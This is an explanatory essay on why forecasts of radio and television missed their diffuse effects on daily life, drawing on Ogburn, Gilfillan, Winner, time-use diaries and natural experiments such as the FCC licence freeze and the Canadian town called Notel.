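# Why technology forecasts miss diffuse everyday cultural effects

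## What counts as a diffuse everyday effect, and as missing one?

Radio, television, the internet and the smartphone changed what people do in the evening, whom they talk to, how they wait for a bus and when they fall asleep. Engineers, journalists, sociologists and government committees all tried to predict the effects of these technologies. A forecast of a machine can be much more or less accurate than a forecast of its place in daily life, as television shows.

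Smithsonian Magazine's *Predictions for Educational TV in the 1930s* reproduces a forecast from 1935, four years before television's public debut at the New York World's Fair. The forecaster expected television to become "a common everyday convenience" that would bring lessons and lectures into the home, along with advertisements for the latest clothes and furniture, travel tours and dozens of other products. The forecast described the device well. According to Mental Floss, 90 percent of American homes had a set roughly two decades after the fair.

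Half a century later, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) observed in *The Whale and the Reactor* that television had become a "universal babysitter", a use that none of the people who perfected it, and few of the people who bought it, had intended. He added that Americans were watching about seven hours a day, and that anyone who had predicted this in the 1930s would have been laughed at. His figure is close to what ratings firms then reported for the time a household kept its set on, and individuals watched much less. Even so, a family with the set on for that long had rearranged a large part of its day, and the 1935 passage mentions lessons and furniture but gives no hint of this change.

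### The four marks

A diffuse effect is a gradual change that is small for each person, reaches many people, and cannot be tied to a single event.

As an invented example, suppose a device leads 100 million people to go to sleep ten minutes later. Hardly any of them would notice, and none would see a doctor about it, but together they would lose about 17 million hours of sleep a night, or six billion hours a year. That total doesn't prove harm. Ten minutes may do nothing to a healthy adult, or it may matter a lot to the minority who were already short of sleep. The average doesn't show which is true, so a study has to include enough people to detect a small shift, and should preferably show who shifted.

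The change is gradual partly because households buy the device in different years, and partly because their habits change slowly after they buy it. A set that comes on for one programme in its first month may be on all evening by its third year. People compare this year with last year and see little difference.

The car had some effects that show up as distinct events and others that don't. According to Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* (2010), the American sociologist William F. Ogburn (1886–1959) pointed out that one car on a city street has no particular social effect, while tens of thousands crossing at the same junction bring injuries, which lead to campaigns to reduce the danger. Each injury has a victim, a place and a date. Winner describes a driver who sees his neighbour out walking, slows down, honks and shouts a dinner invitation across the street. The neighbour can't make it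 out, a car behind starts honking too, and the driver moves on. Over a few decades such moments might change how well neighbours know one another, but police don't record them, so anyone studying that change would need evidence other than accident reports.

Diffuse effects can also be good. If radio made housework a little less lonely for millions of people, that effect was as diffuse as a loss of sleep and as easy to overlook.

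### Immediate and derivative effects

Ogburn studied the effects of inventions on societies for some thirty years. He directed research for President Hoover's committee on social trends, which reported in 1933, and led the federal study *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), the first American government exercise in technological forecasting. He and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan also compiled a list of 150 effects of radio.

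Ogburn separated effects by how directly they follow from the technology. Immediate effects fall on the makers of a technology, who form new firms and occupations, and on its users, who form new habits. He thought users accounted for more of the change than makers did. He expected both to adapt fast, because making or using a technology itself changes their habits. Derivative effects come later, in families, politics and customs, as other people and institutions respond to the new habits. He considered these greater and slower than the immediate effects, and much harder to trace because many causes affect the same institution.

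Ogburn was willing to trace a technology's effects through many steps. In the Society for the History of Technology's obituary, *William Fielding Ogburn*, the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan recalled that Ogburn enjoyed speculating about a link between the tin can and the decline of the birth rate. The steps might be less cooking, more time, more paid work for women, and smaller families, and it is easy to see why nobody has measured how much the tin can contributed.

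An effect can be diffuse whether or not it is immediate. A family's new habit of watching television in the evening is both immediate and diffuse. A job in a television factory is also immediate, but it is not diffuse, because it is a large change for the worker and has a clear start date. A later change in how couples court, if television or the smartphone helped cause it, would be derivative and diffuse. Ogburn's expectation of quick adaptation probably holds for a single household, but across a whole country the immediate effects can take as long to arrive as the device takes to spread.

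His best-known idea, cultural lag, is about this kind of delay. Customs, laws and institutions adjust later than the technology they have to fit, and people live with the mismatch in the meantime. American states, for example, passed workers' compensation laws long after factory machines had begun to injure workers in large numbers. An early study of a new technology may therefore correctly find little change even though the larger adjustment is still to come.

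### What would have happened anyway

Winner's seven hours measure use. Gilfillan saw that use and effect are different quantities, and he gave what Godin considers the most explicit definition of an effect to come out of this circle. It appears in *Invention as a Factor in Economic History* (1945), an article in which Gilfillan also attacked the popular idea that invention determines economic life and hence all history. An effect, he wrote, is the "difference and remainder" after a subtraction:

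effect = what people did with the invention − what they would have done without it, using its substitutes

The quantity that Gilfillan subtracts now goes by the name of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology.

A made-up family in 1955 watches television for three hours an evening. Without a set, they would have listened to the radio for two hours, read for half an hour and talked on the porch for half an hour. Television's effect on their evening is therefore one extra hour of broadcast entertainment, half an hour less reading and half an hour less talk. Reporting three hours as the effect overstates it threefold. The same reasoning applies to television as a babysitter. Winner grants that parents have always had to keep children occupied, and that cartoons are, in one way of looking at it, a new method for an old task. The effect is the difference between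 the cartoons and whatever would have filled the afternoon instead, perhaps a radio serial, an older sister or the street. Calling television a "babysitter" doesn't show whether that difference is large or small.

The subtraction is harder than the example suggests, partly because the substitutes would have changed too. Without television, radio would have kept more of its stars and advertising money, so the radio of 1945 is a poor stand-in for the radio families would have had in 1955. Comparing the evenings of families with and without a set is also unreliable. If most of the street has stopped coming out to the porch, the family without a set has lost its conversation as well, and the comparison will show no loss. Comparing individuals can therefore understate an effect that has already reached everybody.

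Some critics reject the vocabulary of effects altogether. Winner complains that people who study "impacts" wait until "the bulldozer has rolled over us" and then measure the treadmarks. In his view, remaking roles and expectations is part of building and adopting a technology, not a side effect. Raymond Williams argued similarly in *Television* that even the most precise study of effects can stay superficial if nobody has examined the ideas of cause and effect behind its questions. These objections are strong for a technology that nearly everyone has had for decades. Nobody can say confidently what American life in 1985 would have been like without television, because schools, elections, shops and families had all adapted to it. The objections are much weaker for the early years, when some towns have a signal and others don't. Winner needs a comparison too, since his seven hours are striking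 only when compared with the 1930s.

Some researchers hold that the everyday effects of these technologies were smaller than people now assume. By Gilfillan's definition, that could be true even of a device that people use for hours, because an effect is only what remains after the subtraction. If the remainder is close to zero, a forecaster who left it out missed nothing.

### Four kinds of miss

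Where there was a real effect, forecasters can have missed it in any of four ways.

- Nobody listed the effect. Television as babysitter is a likely example, although Winner's evidence is that nobody *intended* it, and someone may have predicted what no one intended.
- Someone listed the effect without any estimate of its size. The radio list that Ogburn and Gilfillan published in 1933 includes "Home duties and isolation more pleasant", with nothing on how much more pleasant, or for how many people.
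- Forecasters expected the effect in the wrong direction, or for the wrong users. A New York Times reporter, whom Mental Floss quotes, thought the average American family "hasn't time" for television.
- Someone foresaw the effect and then nobody watched for it. Ogburn's 1937 study singled out television for attention, according to Old Magazine Articles, a site that collects the period press. If no agency then recorded how households spent their evenings before the sets arrived, television's effect on evenings belongs in this group.

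The sections on radio, television, the internet and smartphones sort their cases by these four kinds because the remedies differ. For example, a more imaginative forecaster doesn't help where someone had already written the effect down.

Some cases will be hard to classify. Showing that nobody listed an effect would require reading everything written at the time, so "never listed" usually means that no one has yet found a listing. It is also possible to give forecasters too much credit. A list of 150 effects is bound to contain some that came true, and a forecaster who writes that a habit may change "a bit" has taken almost no risk of being wrong. Ogburn recognized this weakness, writing that one can often identify the direction in which an invention will push, but that it is hard to say whether the push will be "significant or negligible", and that some other factor may cancel it.

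### Right about the device, wrong about the evening

Forecasters of devices have the advantage that much of the work is already visible. Ogburn and Gilfillan put the median interval between an invention's origin and its readiness for commerce at thirty-three years, and Ogburn concluded that most of the inventions that would influence American institutions over the next generation already existed. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate from laboratories and patents. Inventions could still fail, and Ogburn listed technical faults, costs, rival products and public opinion among the causes.

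Forecasters have nothing comparable for an evening at home twenty years from now. The obvious shortcut is to add the machine to what people already do, and the 1935 forecaster did roughly that. Radio already carried lectures, and some subjects are hard to teach without diagrams, so the forecaster expected television to carry lectures with diagrams. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out the possibility that people with a screen in the living room would mostly want something else from it.

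The New York Times reporter made the same mistake in the other direction. The reporter objected that people must sit and keep their eyes on the screen, which was true. Television leaves the hands and eyes much less free for ironing than radio does. But the reporter wrongly assumed that the family's spare time was fixed and already full. Families made room by giving up other activities or doing them in front of the set. A forecaster could get every technical property of television right and still make this error, because whether families would make room depended on what they were willing to give up, and they had not yet had to choose.

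Winner adds another reason, arguing that people judge a new device on narrow grounds: whether it meets a particular need, works better than its predecessor, makes a profit or offers a convenience. A manufacturer or buyer can answer all of those questions about a television set without considering its effect on bedtime. The wider change then appears later as surprising "side effects". Winner doesn't test this interpretation against a body of forecasts, but it fits the 1935 passage, which is largely about what television could deliver to the home.

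### What can show that an effect happened

Researchers have three main ways to find a diffuse effect. In a time-use diary, people record everything they did in a day. Comparing diaries from before and after a technology arrived shows which activities grew and which shrank, but not why. A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or geography, such as a broadcast signal that reached one town years before the next, to compare people with and without the technology. This method comes closest to Gilfillan's subtraction for a whole community, provided that the towns were otherwise alike. In a trial, researchers pick at random who will use a device or give it up. This shows how the device affected those people during those weeks, but their friends usually go on using it, so the trial can't show what life would be like if nobody had it.

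## What did people expect of radio, and what did it change?

Radio spread so quickly that forecasters had very little time to predict its effects. In March 1922, according to The Nation's *Radio as a Revolutionist* (1922), Secretary Hoover estimated that between 600,000 and a million American amateurs had some kind of receiver, most of them acquired within the past year. By 1935 broadcasting companies counted about 21.5 million homes with a set and 78 million more or less habitual listeners. Anyone who wrote about radio in the home during the 1930s was therefore partly describing what people already did.

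### Solitude, conversation and the voter at home

The writer in The Nation was mostly delighted by radio, and thought it hard to exaggerate what broadcasts would mean for men in lonely places. But the writer also feared that some future Thoreau might go to the woods for quiet and hear a saxophone from a Boy Scout camp's loudspeaker, and that people might stop thinking for themselves once the station owners' favoured speakers entered every home night after night. The writer then partly withdrew these fears, saying they were perhaps those of "a crotchety generation that is passing".

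The saxophone in the woods is a good early description of a diffuse effect, because each intrusion is trivial. The writer did not estimate how many people wanted quiet or how much of it they would lose.

In 1929 the Forum, a monthly magazine, ran a pair of essays for and against radio, and the National Humanities Center's *The Radio* reprints long passages from both. Jack Woodford, who wrote pulp fiction, thought radio was killing conversation. In his account, a typical couple used to repeat to their guests the opinions they had read in the morning paper. Now the guests sat around the set, sipped watered gin and occasionally nodded. By that account, radio had replaced only second-hand editorials, which were not much to lose. Woodford gave no evidence that real living rooms had gone quiet. He also expected the loudspeaker to go out of fashion, as ornamental iron deer had. He was wrong about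 that, but he may still have been right that people talked less when the radio was on.

James Harbord, a retired general, defended radio, in which he had a commercial interest as president of the Radio Corporation of America. He reported that between thirty and forty million people had heard the candidates' radio speeches in the previous presidential campaign. He argued that radio was taking mob feeling out of politics, because a speaker at a rally works on a crowd whose members excite one another, while a radio listener sits alone at home, where gestures are wasted and only the logic of the case can move him. Harbord also predicted that voters would see the candidates as well as hear them in 1932, and that international broadcasting would work for lasting peace.

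### The list of 150 effects

The list that Ogburn and Gilfillan published in 1933, which Godin reprints in full, covers far more ground than these essays. Its 150 entries fall under eleven headings. Government and politics is the longest, with 25 entries. Education has 18, as does industry and business, and transport has 10. Home life has no heading, and most of the effects on it that the two men listed are among the 20 entries under "Miscellaneous", including pleasanter home duties (no. 148).

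No. 135 is a report rather than a forecast: "Late hours have been ruled against in dormitories and homes." People were already listening to the radio late enough at night for colleges or parents to make rules against it. The entry doesn't give the hour, the number of households or whether the rules worked.

Much of the list records effects that had already happened. Radio sales had already cut into the phonograph business, and writing letters to celebrities was already common. A few entries are more speculative, such as the claim that radio had "perhaps encouraged a little" the growth of suburbs. But commercial broadcasting was twelve years old by then, so crediting Ogburn and Gilfillan with 150 predictions would be too generous.

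They also gave almost no sizes for the effects. The one large number is 200,000, for jobs. Two years later the broadcasting companies' own figure for the radio industry was 100,000, though the two counts may cover different trades. Elsewhere they used words like "slight", "somewhat" and "a bit". They didn't rank the effects either. An effect on every housewife in the country and the setting of clocks by radio each get one line.

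Some entries describe opposite effects. No. 51 is that radio gives women's clubs topics to discuss, and no. 134 is that some clubs find it a competitor. Each was probably true of some clubs, but the list doesn't show whether clubs as a whole would gain or lose members.

Later, in 1952, Ogburn suggested a rough way to apportion influence. If four causes converge on a change, he wrote, each contributes a quarter of it. If six more converge on the next change in the chain, the original invention's share falls to a tenth. This helps explain his view that derivative effects weaken further along the chain. But the method assumes that all causes have equal weight, and a forecaster would need to find out how much each one matters.

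### Listening while doing something else

In *The Psychology of Radio*, the social psychologists Cantril and Allport (1935) offered a "critical sifting" of the list, which they noted Ogburn and Gilfillan had given without discussion. They admitted that there was no demonstrated proof for some of the changes they described.

Cantril and Allport found people doing other things while the radio was on, unlike Woodford's guests and Harbord's voter, who sit and listen. Housewives worked, sewed or played bridge with the set on, and students prepared assignments to muted jazz. The two psychologists thought attention shifted between the task and the sound. They expected this to matter little for routine housework, where earlier research had found background music helpful, but rather more for study.

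Cantril and Allport estimated that Americans spent nearly a billion hours a week listening to the radio, against about 150 million at the cinema. That is just under 13 hours a week for each of 78 million listeners. But a woman who listened while ironing for two hours may not have changed her schedule at all. The radio changed how those two hours felt, which a time-use diary with one line for each hour would miss.

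Other changes did affect people's daily schedules. Children came home from play an hour earlier to hear the serial *Little Orphan Annie*. Adolescent boys often stayed in for a favourite comedian instead of taking a chance on the local film. A housewife might find the radio more entertaining than gossip over the back fence. Cantril and Allport thought these changes did the family some good, and reported them as observations, without counts.

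Azriel Eisenberg surveyed more than 3,000 New York children aged ten to thirteen, and about a third said they lay awake thinking of things they had heard on the radio. The survey can't show whether the same children would otherwise have lain awake over a film or a ghost story. Paul Lazarsfeld reported that fewer Austrian children were learning an instrument since radio arrived, but other changes in Austrian families' lives in those years, including the Depression, may have contributed to the decline.

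In 1944 Lazarsfeld's colleague Herta Herzog compared women who followed daytime serials with women who didn't. She found little sign that the listeners were more cut off from social life, though critics suspected them of living through the characters for lack of company. Many listeners said that the serials gave them an emotional release or advice they could use. Because women chose whether to listen, the comparison can't show how a woman's day would have gone without the serials, but it is evidence against the idea that the serials had replaced her neighbours.

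In the 1980s the British media scholar Shaun Moores interviewed elderly people in the north of England about their first radio sets. They remembered early radio as a man's hobby. The sets were unreliable and often had headphones, and the rest of the family had to keep quiet while the man searched for a station. Over the following years, loudspeakers, simpler sets and programmes timed to the household's day made radio into company for women at home. If these memories are reliable after half a century, a forecaster who watched only the first few years would have expected radio to make home life worse for women, when it later made their afternoons less lonely.

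There is a fair case that radio changed home life only modestly. People did much of their listening while doing work they would have done anyway, and some of it replaced phonographs and pianos, whose sales Ogburn and Gilfillan recorded as falling. There is no good estimate showing a larger effect.

### Votes and relief payments

Economists have since been able to produce good estimates of some of radio's political effects because officials had recorded votes and relief payments place by place. The American census of 1930 also recorded which households had a radio, but it did not record daily habits such as when people went to bed.

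Ogburn and Gilfillan expected radio to make politics calmer, or thought it already had. Item 113 in their list is that appeals to the prejudice of local groups had lessened, and item 114 is that campaign speeches tended to be "more logical and cogent". Cantril and Allport largely agreed. Their evidence included an evening in Boston when an evangelist drew too large a crowd for one hall, and the overflow listened through a loudspeaker in a hall below. When he asked everyone who was glad he had come to raise a hand, nearly 1,500 people in the main hall did so, but only two in the lower hall. The collection basins overflowed in the main hall and held copper and nickel coins in the lower one.

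The two audiences seemed alike and heard the same words, so this was a decent test of whether a loudspeaker can whip up a crowd, but a poor one of whether a voice heard at home every week can change someone's mind. Cantril and Allport saw some of the danger, writing that radio could create racial hatred even if it could not itself achieve a lynching. Yet they also called radio inherently "a foe of Fascism" and thought that dictators who used it were perverting its natural properties.

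German elections offer a test of that last claim. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two changes in what the stations broadcast. In 1929 the Weimar government introduced political news slanted in its own favour and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations carried Nazi propaganda. The study predicts radio reception in each place from the location and power of the transmitters, then compares how the Nazi vote changed in places with and without a signal.

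The Nazis gained less support in places with good radio reception while the government controlled the news, but more in those places once they controlled it themselves. The researchers calculate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2, and 41.0 percent in March 1933 instead of 43.9. This reversal is persuasive evidence of radio's influence, because any hidden difference between places with good and bad reception would have had to reverse its effect at the same time. The Nazis also used arrests and violence in early 1933, but these could explain the result only if they were more common where reception was good.

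The effects were modest compared with the Nazis' overall rise. Five weeks of radio propaganda account for about a quarter of the party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933. Later broadcasts against Jews increased denunciations where anti-Semitism had long been strong, and backfired where it had been weak. On this evidence, radio did not favor any particular politics but helped whoever ran the stations, much as The Nation's writer had feared.

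In America, where preachers could buy airtime, Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who mixed populism with anti-Semitism, reached about 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, studied his campaign against Franklin Roosevelt by comparing similar counties where Coughlin's signal happened to be stronger or weaker, partly because of the terrain. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of how much exposure varied between counties, cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points, according to the summary in sciencenews.dk's *Tianyi Wang*.

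In the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), an interview about the study, Wang estimated that Coughlin's broadcasts turned about 28 percent of listeners who did not already oppose Roosevelt against him. Studies of news media typically find persuasion rates between 6 and 20 percent. Cities with more exposure to Coughlin were also more likely to form a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, but only after his broadcasts became more anti-Semitic in the late 1930s. This timing makes it less likely that he was simply popular in places that already had pro-Nazi sympathies.

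These results don't fit Harbord's idea that a listener alone at home would respond only to logic. Harbord had admired Hoover for "talking confidentially to a whole continent", and the writer Wallace Stegner heard the same confidential quality in Coughlin's voice. Apparently, people could still trust a friendly voice when they listened away from a crowd.

Nos. 113 and 114 may nevertheless have been right about the major parties. Wang and the German team measured votes, but testing whether speeches became more logical would require comparing speeches. A candidate on a national network has a reason to drop slurs that please only one county. But the forecasters seem to have overlooked prejudices that a national audience shares.

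Radio also had a political effect that they apparently did not list. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, found that American counties with many radio listeners received more relief money during the New Deal. The reasoning is that politicians had more to gain from spending where people had radios. In the early 1920s many farmers had no daily paper and would never have heard a politician's promise to help them, so the promise won few votes. Ten years later the politician could tell them by radio and claim the credit afterwards.

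An earlier version, Strömberg's *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (1999), estimates the size of the effect using about 3,000 counties and a relief programme that distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935. State governors divided the money among counties. The share of households with a radio ranged from under 1 percent to 78 percent across counties. Controlling for income, unemployment and many other differences, a county one standard deviation higher in radio ownership received 11 percent more relief money. Average relief was about $20 per inhabitant, so the difference was roughly two dollars per person, and no recipient could have traced it to a neighbour's radio.

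The same work suggests that one in ten people who got a radio began to vote because of it. Strömberg based that estimate on changes within counties over time, which removes fixed differences between counties, such as in political interest. The relief result is weaker because it compares different counties in a single period. It also concerns how each state's money was divided, so it can't show that radio made relief more generous overall.

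### Where the forecasts missed

| Effect | What people wrote at the time | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company during housework | Ogburn and Gilfillan, no. 148 | Listed without a size |
| More people voting | Cantril and Allport expected greater interest among voters | Listed without a size |
| Calmer, less prejudiced politics | Harbord; Ogburn and Gilfillan, nos. 113 and 114 | Wrong direction, at least for Coughlin and Nazi Germany |
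| Relief money going to places with more listeners | No entry in the 1933 list | Never listed, as far as is known |
| Late nights | Ogburn and Gilfillan, no. 135; Eisenberg's survey | Foreseen, then not watched |
| Less conversation at home | Woodford | Foreseen, then not watched |

The entry for conversation is the least secure, because there may have been no loss. Herzog's serial listeners were not noticeably isolated, and Woodford himself described the conversation he mourned as poor. Company during housework could arguably move to the group of effects that nobody tracked, since Herzog asked women what they got from the serials only after listening had become a habit, when it was too late to ask how lonely their afternoons had been before.

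Researchers could have tracked late nights more easily. Colleges and parents were already making rules about them in 1933, so researchers knew to ask about bedtime and could have asked the same households the same question every year.

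## What did people expect of television, and what did it change?

Forecasters had more time to think about television than about radio. Ogburn's federal committee wrote about it in 1937, when hardly any American owned a set. Thirteen years later, fewer than 8 percent of the country's 42 million families had one (Siepmann, *Radio, Television and Society*, 1950). Godin quotes Ogburn's view that inventions take long enough to go from first development to full use "to permit time for study and planning", and this was true of television. Broadcasters, critics and officials used the time to write forecasts, but few people recorded how families spent their evenings before the sets arrived.

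### Family, learning, politics and taste

The 1937 report listed television, the mechanical cotton picker and synthetic rubber among thirteen inventions that planning boards should study at once. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary, the committee thought television might put theatres into millions of homes and strengthen propaganda aimed at a "none too critical human race". It also thought that television, talking books and talking pictures might together change schools radically. The summary doesn't mention which activities families would give up to watch television at home.

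Two years later David Sarnoff, the president of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), published an article on television's influence on society, which RCA's *Pioneering in Television* (1946) reprints. He used Ogburn's term "derivative effects" and looked several decades ahead. Sarnoff expected Americans to have more leisure, live in scattered small houses and be "of predominantly mature years", with television as perhaps their main source of entertainment, news and education. His optimism is not surprising, since RCA made television sets and owned the NBC network. Instead of aging, the country grew younger with the baby boom. The median age fell from 30 in 1950 to 28 in 1970, and many early sets went into homes with small children. Because he expected an older audience, Sarnoff had little reason to consider that parents might use television as a babysitter.

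Forecasters mostly expected television to keep families at home together. The American Historical Association's *What Is the Future of Television?* (1945), a pamphlet for American soldiers, passed on a former radio commissioner's prediction that families would leave their cars idle and give up films, best-selling novels and long telephone calls to gather round the screen. The pamphlet added that people might arrange their furniture to face the set and choose curtains that kept daylight off afternoon football. None of the other forecasters described a household's evening so concretely. The prediction about cars was wrong, since Americans drove far more after the war.

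Rudolf Arnheim, a psychologist of art, expected television viewing to be lonely. His 1935 essay on television, included in *Film as Art*, ends with a hermit in his room, hundreds of miles from the scene he is watching, who can't laugh or applaud without feeling ridiculous. Arnheim granted that millions would see the same programmes, but he thought that doing things at the same time was different from doing them together.

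By 1950 Siepmann could consult surveys, including one in which 66 percent of respondents said television had brought the whole family closer and 92 percent said their family often watched the same programme together. He doubted that "a family grouped in silence around a television receiver" had gained much. Both he and the respondents could have been right, because people can enjoy sitting together and still talk less.

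On learning and taste, the forecasters disagreed mainly about what people would choose to watch. Sarnoff thought Americans might reach the highest general cultural level of any people in history. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his 1942 book, Orrin Dunlap foresaw "a tremendous educational force". Hutchinson, who had managed television programmes for NBC, argued in *Here Is Television* (1950) that television's programmes would have to be better than radio's because television needs undivided attention. He also thought television should do more for peace than any other material force.

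The soldiers' pamphlet compared these hopes with what people already listened to. Over 70 percent of night-time radio programmes in 1942 were not educational, and the pamphlet argued that there was little reason to think people would choose a demonstration of synthetic rubber over Hedy Lamarr. Siepmann argued that because television cost four or five times as much as radio, sponsors would demand the largest possible audience, and programmes would drift towards whatever offended or bored the fewest people. These arguments from habit and cost held up better than those based on what television could do. In 1961 Newton Minow, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), called American television "a vast wasteland".

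Arnheim also worried that television could harm learning whatever programmes were chosen. He argued that people had developed concepts because they couldn't show one another what they had seen, and had to select, compare and think to describe it in words. If they could simply point, he wrote, "the mind shrinks".

Arnheim expected that citizens who could watch parliaments and trials would feel more concerned with their country's affairs. Sarnoff thought a candidate's appearance might matter more. In *Television: Medium of the Future* (1949), Maurice Gorham raised and dismissed the fear that voters would choose candidates for their faces rather than their real qualities.

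Some forecasts were too grand to check. In a 1938 Harper's column, reprinted by Teachout (2019) in *Almanac*, the essayist E. B. White called television "the test of the modern world" and expected it to be either an unbearable disturbance of the peace or "a saving radiance in the sky". Ten years later, he guessed more narrowly that people able to see nearly everything might end up "specially interested in almost nothing" (quoted in ArtsJournal, 2009).

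### What people gave up to watch

A 1937 newspaper article, *The Mental Effects of Television*, asked in its subheading whether people would be able to resist a screen in the same room. The first surveys suggested that many could not. Siepmann cites a study by Thomas Coffin of Hofstra College in which film-going and reading fell by about a fifth, other paid entertainment by about a third, radio listening by nearly half, and attendance at sports events only slightly. Later studies found that people were returning to some of their old radio programmes, and Oscar Katz, research director at CBS, warned against treating such surveys as predictions.

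Siepmann made two predictions that illustrate Katz's point. He thought women at home would stay with radio during the day, because television requires watching as well as listening. Film executives said that losing 20 to 25 percent of revenue would ruin cinemas, but he saw no sign that cinemas would lose that much. The networks moved daytime serials to television, and by the end of 1960 they had dropped the radio ones. Cinema attendance in the United States roughly halved between the late 1940s and the late 1950s, though the fall began before most families had a set. Other forecasts overestimated television's effect. In the late 1940s, Time reported a forecast by the new Television Research Institute that cinemas would be "practically empty by 1955".

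Children's time changed more than adults'. A CBS and Rutgers University study, which Siepmann also cites, found that children aged six to twelve in homes with television watched for more than two hours an evening. Before, they had probably spent little more than half an hour listening to evening radio. History Matters, an American history site, reprints a researcher's account of similar findings. Some viewing replaced radio, films and comics, but a child's total time with mass media roughly doubled when the family bought a set. The rest of the viewing time came from hobbies, outdoor play and helping at home.

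For *Television and the Child* (1958), Hilde Himmelweit, A. N. Oppenheim and Pamela Vince tested children in Norwich, England, before a transmitter brought television to the area. A year later they compared children whose families had bought a set with similar children whose families had not. They also compared viewers with matched non-viewers in four other cities. Viewers watched for eleven to thirteen hours a week and gave up mainly radio, comics and some cinema. Their book reading fell at first and then recovered. They went to bed about twenty minutes later, but lost less sleep than that because they had previously spent some of the time reading or playing in bed. These effects are modest, and a study that ends after a few months can overstate them by missing a recovery like the one in reading.

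The largest comparison of adults used time-use diaries that the Hungarian sociologist Alexander Szalai coordinated in twelve countries in 1965 and 1966. Nearly 30,000 people filled them in. Many households in several of the countries still had no set, so the American sociologist John Robinson could compare owners with non-owners. Owners spent less time on radio, books and the cinema, as expected, but they also visited friends less, did a little less housework and slept about ten to fifteen minutes less. Robinson concluded that television had changed how people used their time more than the car had. But owners also differed from non-owners in other ways, including income, and single-day diaries can't fully separate the effects of television from those differences.

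In Robinson's later American diaries, adults watched about ten hours of television a week in 1965 and fifteen in 1975, counting only the time when it was their main activity. That is far below the seven hours a day in Winner's complaint, but television was still the largest single use of free time.

### How a freeze on licences became an experiment

An administrative delay gave researchers a better comparison. In 1948 the FCC, which licenses American stations, stopped processing new applications while it worked out how to prevent interference. People in the industry hoped it would resume within six months. In March 1950, by Siepmann's count, 330 applicants were still waiting, and the freeze lasted until 1952. For almost four years, some cities had television while others that had applied for it did not.

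Suppose an early city got its station just before the freeze, while a late city of similar size applied a few months afterwards and had to wait. Between 1946 and 1950, turnout falls by four points in the early city and by two in the late one. The late city shows roughly what would have happened anyway, so television's estimated effect is:

(−4) − (−2) = −2 percentage points

When the late city gets its own station in 1953, its turnout should start to fall relative to the early city's. If it does, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation.

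The numbers are invented, but the economists used the same reasoning. It works only if the two cities were on similar paths beforehand. Cities that got television early were larger and richer, so the economists also had to adjust for income and population. The method also misses any effect that television had on the whole country. If a party redesigned its national campaign for the cameras, voters in both cities saw the change, so the subtraction removed its effect.

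Matthew Gentzkow's *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006) applied this method to American elections. Turnout fell after television arrived, most clearly in midterm congressional elections, where it fell by about two percentage points per decade of exposure. Gentzkow estimated that television accounted for a quarter to a half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s. Newspaper reading, radio listening and political knowledge all dropped when a station opened. Local papers covered congressional races heavily and early television hardly did, so people who switched from newspapers to television learned less about their own candidates.

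Arnheim expected television to involve people more closely in public life, as radio seems to have done by bringing more people to the polls. The two probably had different effects because radio reached farmers who had no daily paper, while television drew many people away from theirs.

There is weaker evidence for the better-known story that John F. Kennedy won the first presidential debate of 1960 among television viewers and lost it among radio listeners. The story comes mainly from a single poll that included few radio listeners, who may have favoured Richard Nixon beforehand. In a 2003 study, the political scientist James Druckman played the debate to volunteers as either video or sound alone. Those who watched were more likely to think Kennedy had won, and they judged the candidates more on personality. So Sarnoff was probably right about appearances, although the experiment can't show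 how many votes they changed in 1960.

Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008) used the staggered arrival of television stations to test the belief that early viewing damages children's minds. They compared the test scores of American pupils in a 1965 national survey who had had different amounts of television before starting school. They estimated that an extra year of television raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero, but it rules out a loss larger than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The gains were largest for children whose mothers had little schooling or whose families didn't speak English at home. Television may have exposed these children to more English than the activities it replaced.

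That result comes from American programmes of the 1950s and may not hold for other television. Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed (2019) studied the spread of cable television across Norwegian municipalities, which brought commercial channels with much lighter entertainment. Boys who grew up with more exposure to cable scored lower on ability tests and were less likely to finish secondary school.

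Karen Hennigan and colleagues (1982) compared crime in cities that got television before the freeze with crime in cities that got it afterward. Larceny rose after television arrived, first in the early cities and then, several years later, in the late ones. They found no consistent rise in violent crime, which most critics had feared. They suggested that poorer viewers had become more resentful as they watched people on the screen enjoying goods the viewers couldn't afford, though their data couldn't confirm that motive.

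### Places where the signal came late

The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams learned of a Canadian town that was about to get television in 1973, after years in which its valley had blocked the signal. In *The Impact of Television* (1986), she and her colleagues called it Notel and compared it with two similar towns, one with a single Canadian channel and another that also received American networks. They tested people in all three towns just before Notel got its signal and again two years later.

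Before television arrived, children in Notel thought of more unusual uses for everyday objects on a creativity test than children in the other towns. Two years after it arrived, that advantage had gone. Playground observers recorded more physical and verbal aggression among Notel's young children, with no comparable rise in the other towns. People in Notel had also gone to more sports, dances and club meetings than people in the other towns, but their attendance fell after television arrived.

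These results fit the popular view of television unusually well, but they come from one small town, where a new teacher or a closed dance hall could have changed some of the numbers. Tony Charlton and colleagues filmed school playgrounds on St Helena, a British island in the South Atlantic, before broadcast television arrived in 1995 and again five years later. They found no general rise in aggression. Families and schools on the island watched children closely, which may explain the difference from Notel. Notel's rise may also have had some other cause.

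The evidence on social life is stronger, because Benjamin Olken (2009) found a similar pattern in more than 600 villages on Java, in Indonesia. Mountains block some television signals and not others, so neighbouring villages can receive different numbers of channels. Each extra channel came with about a quarter of an hour more television and radio a day, about 7 percent fewer social groups in the village, and 11 percent fewer group meetings attended by each adult. People in villages with better reception also reported less trust in others. But despite the drop in meetings, Olken found no sign of worse village government, even when he measured how much money went missing from a road project.

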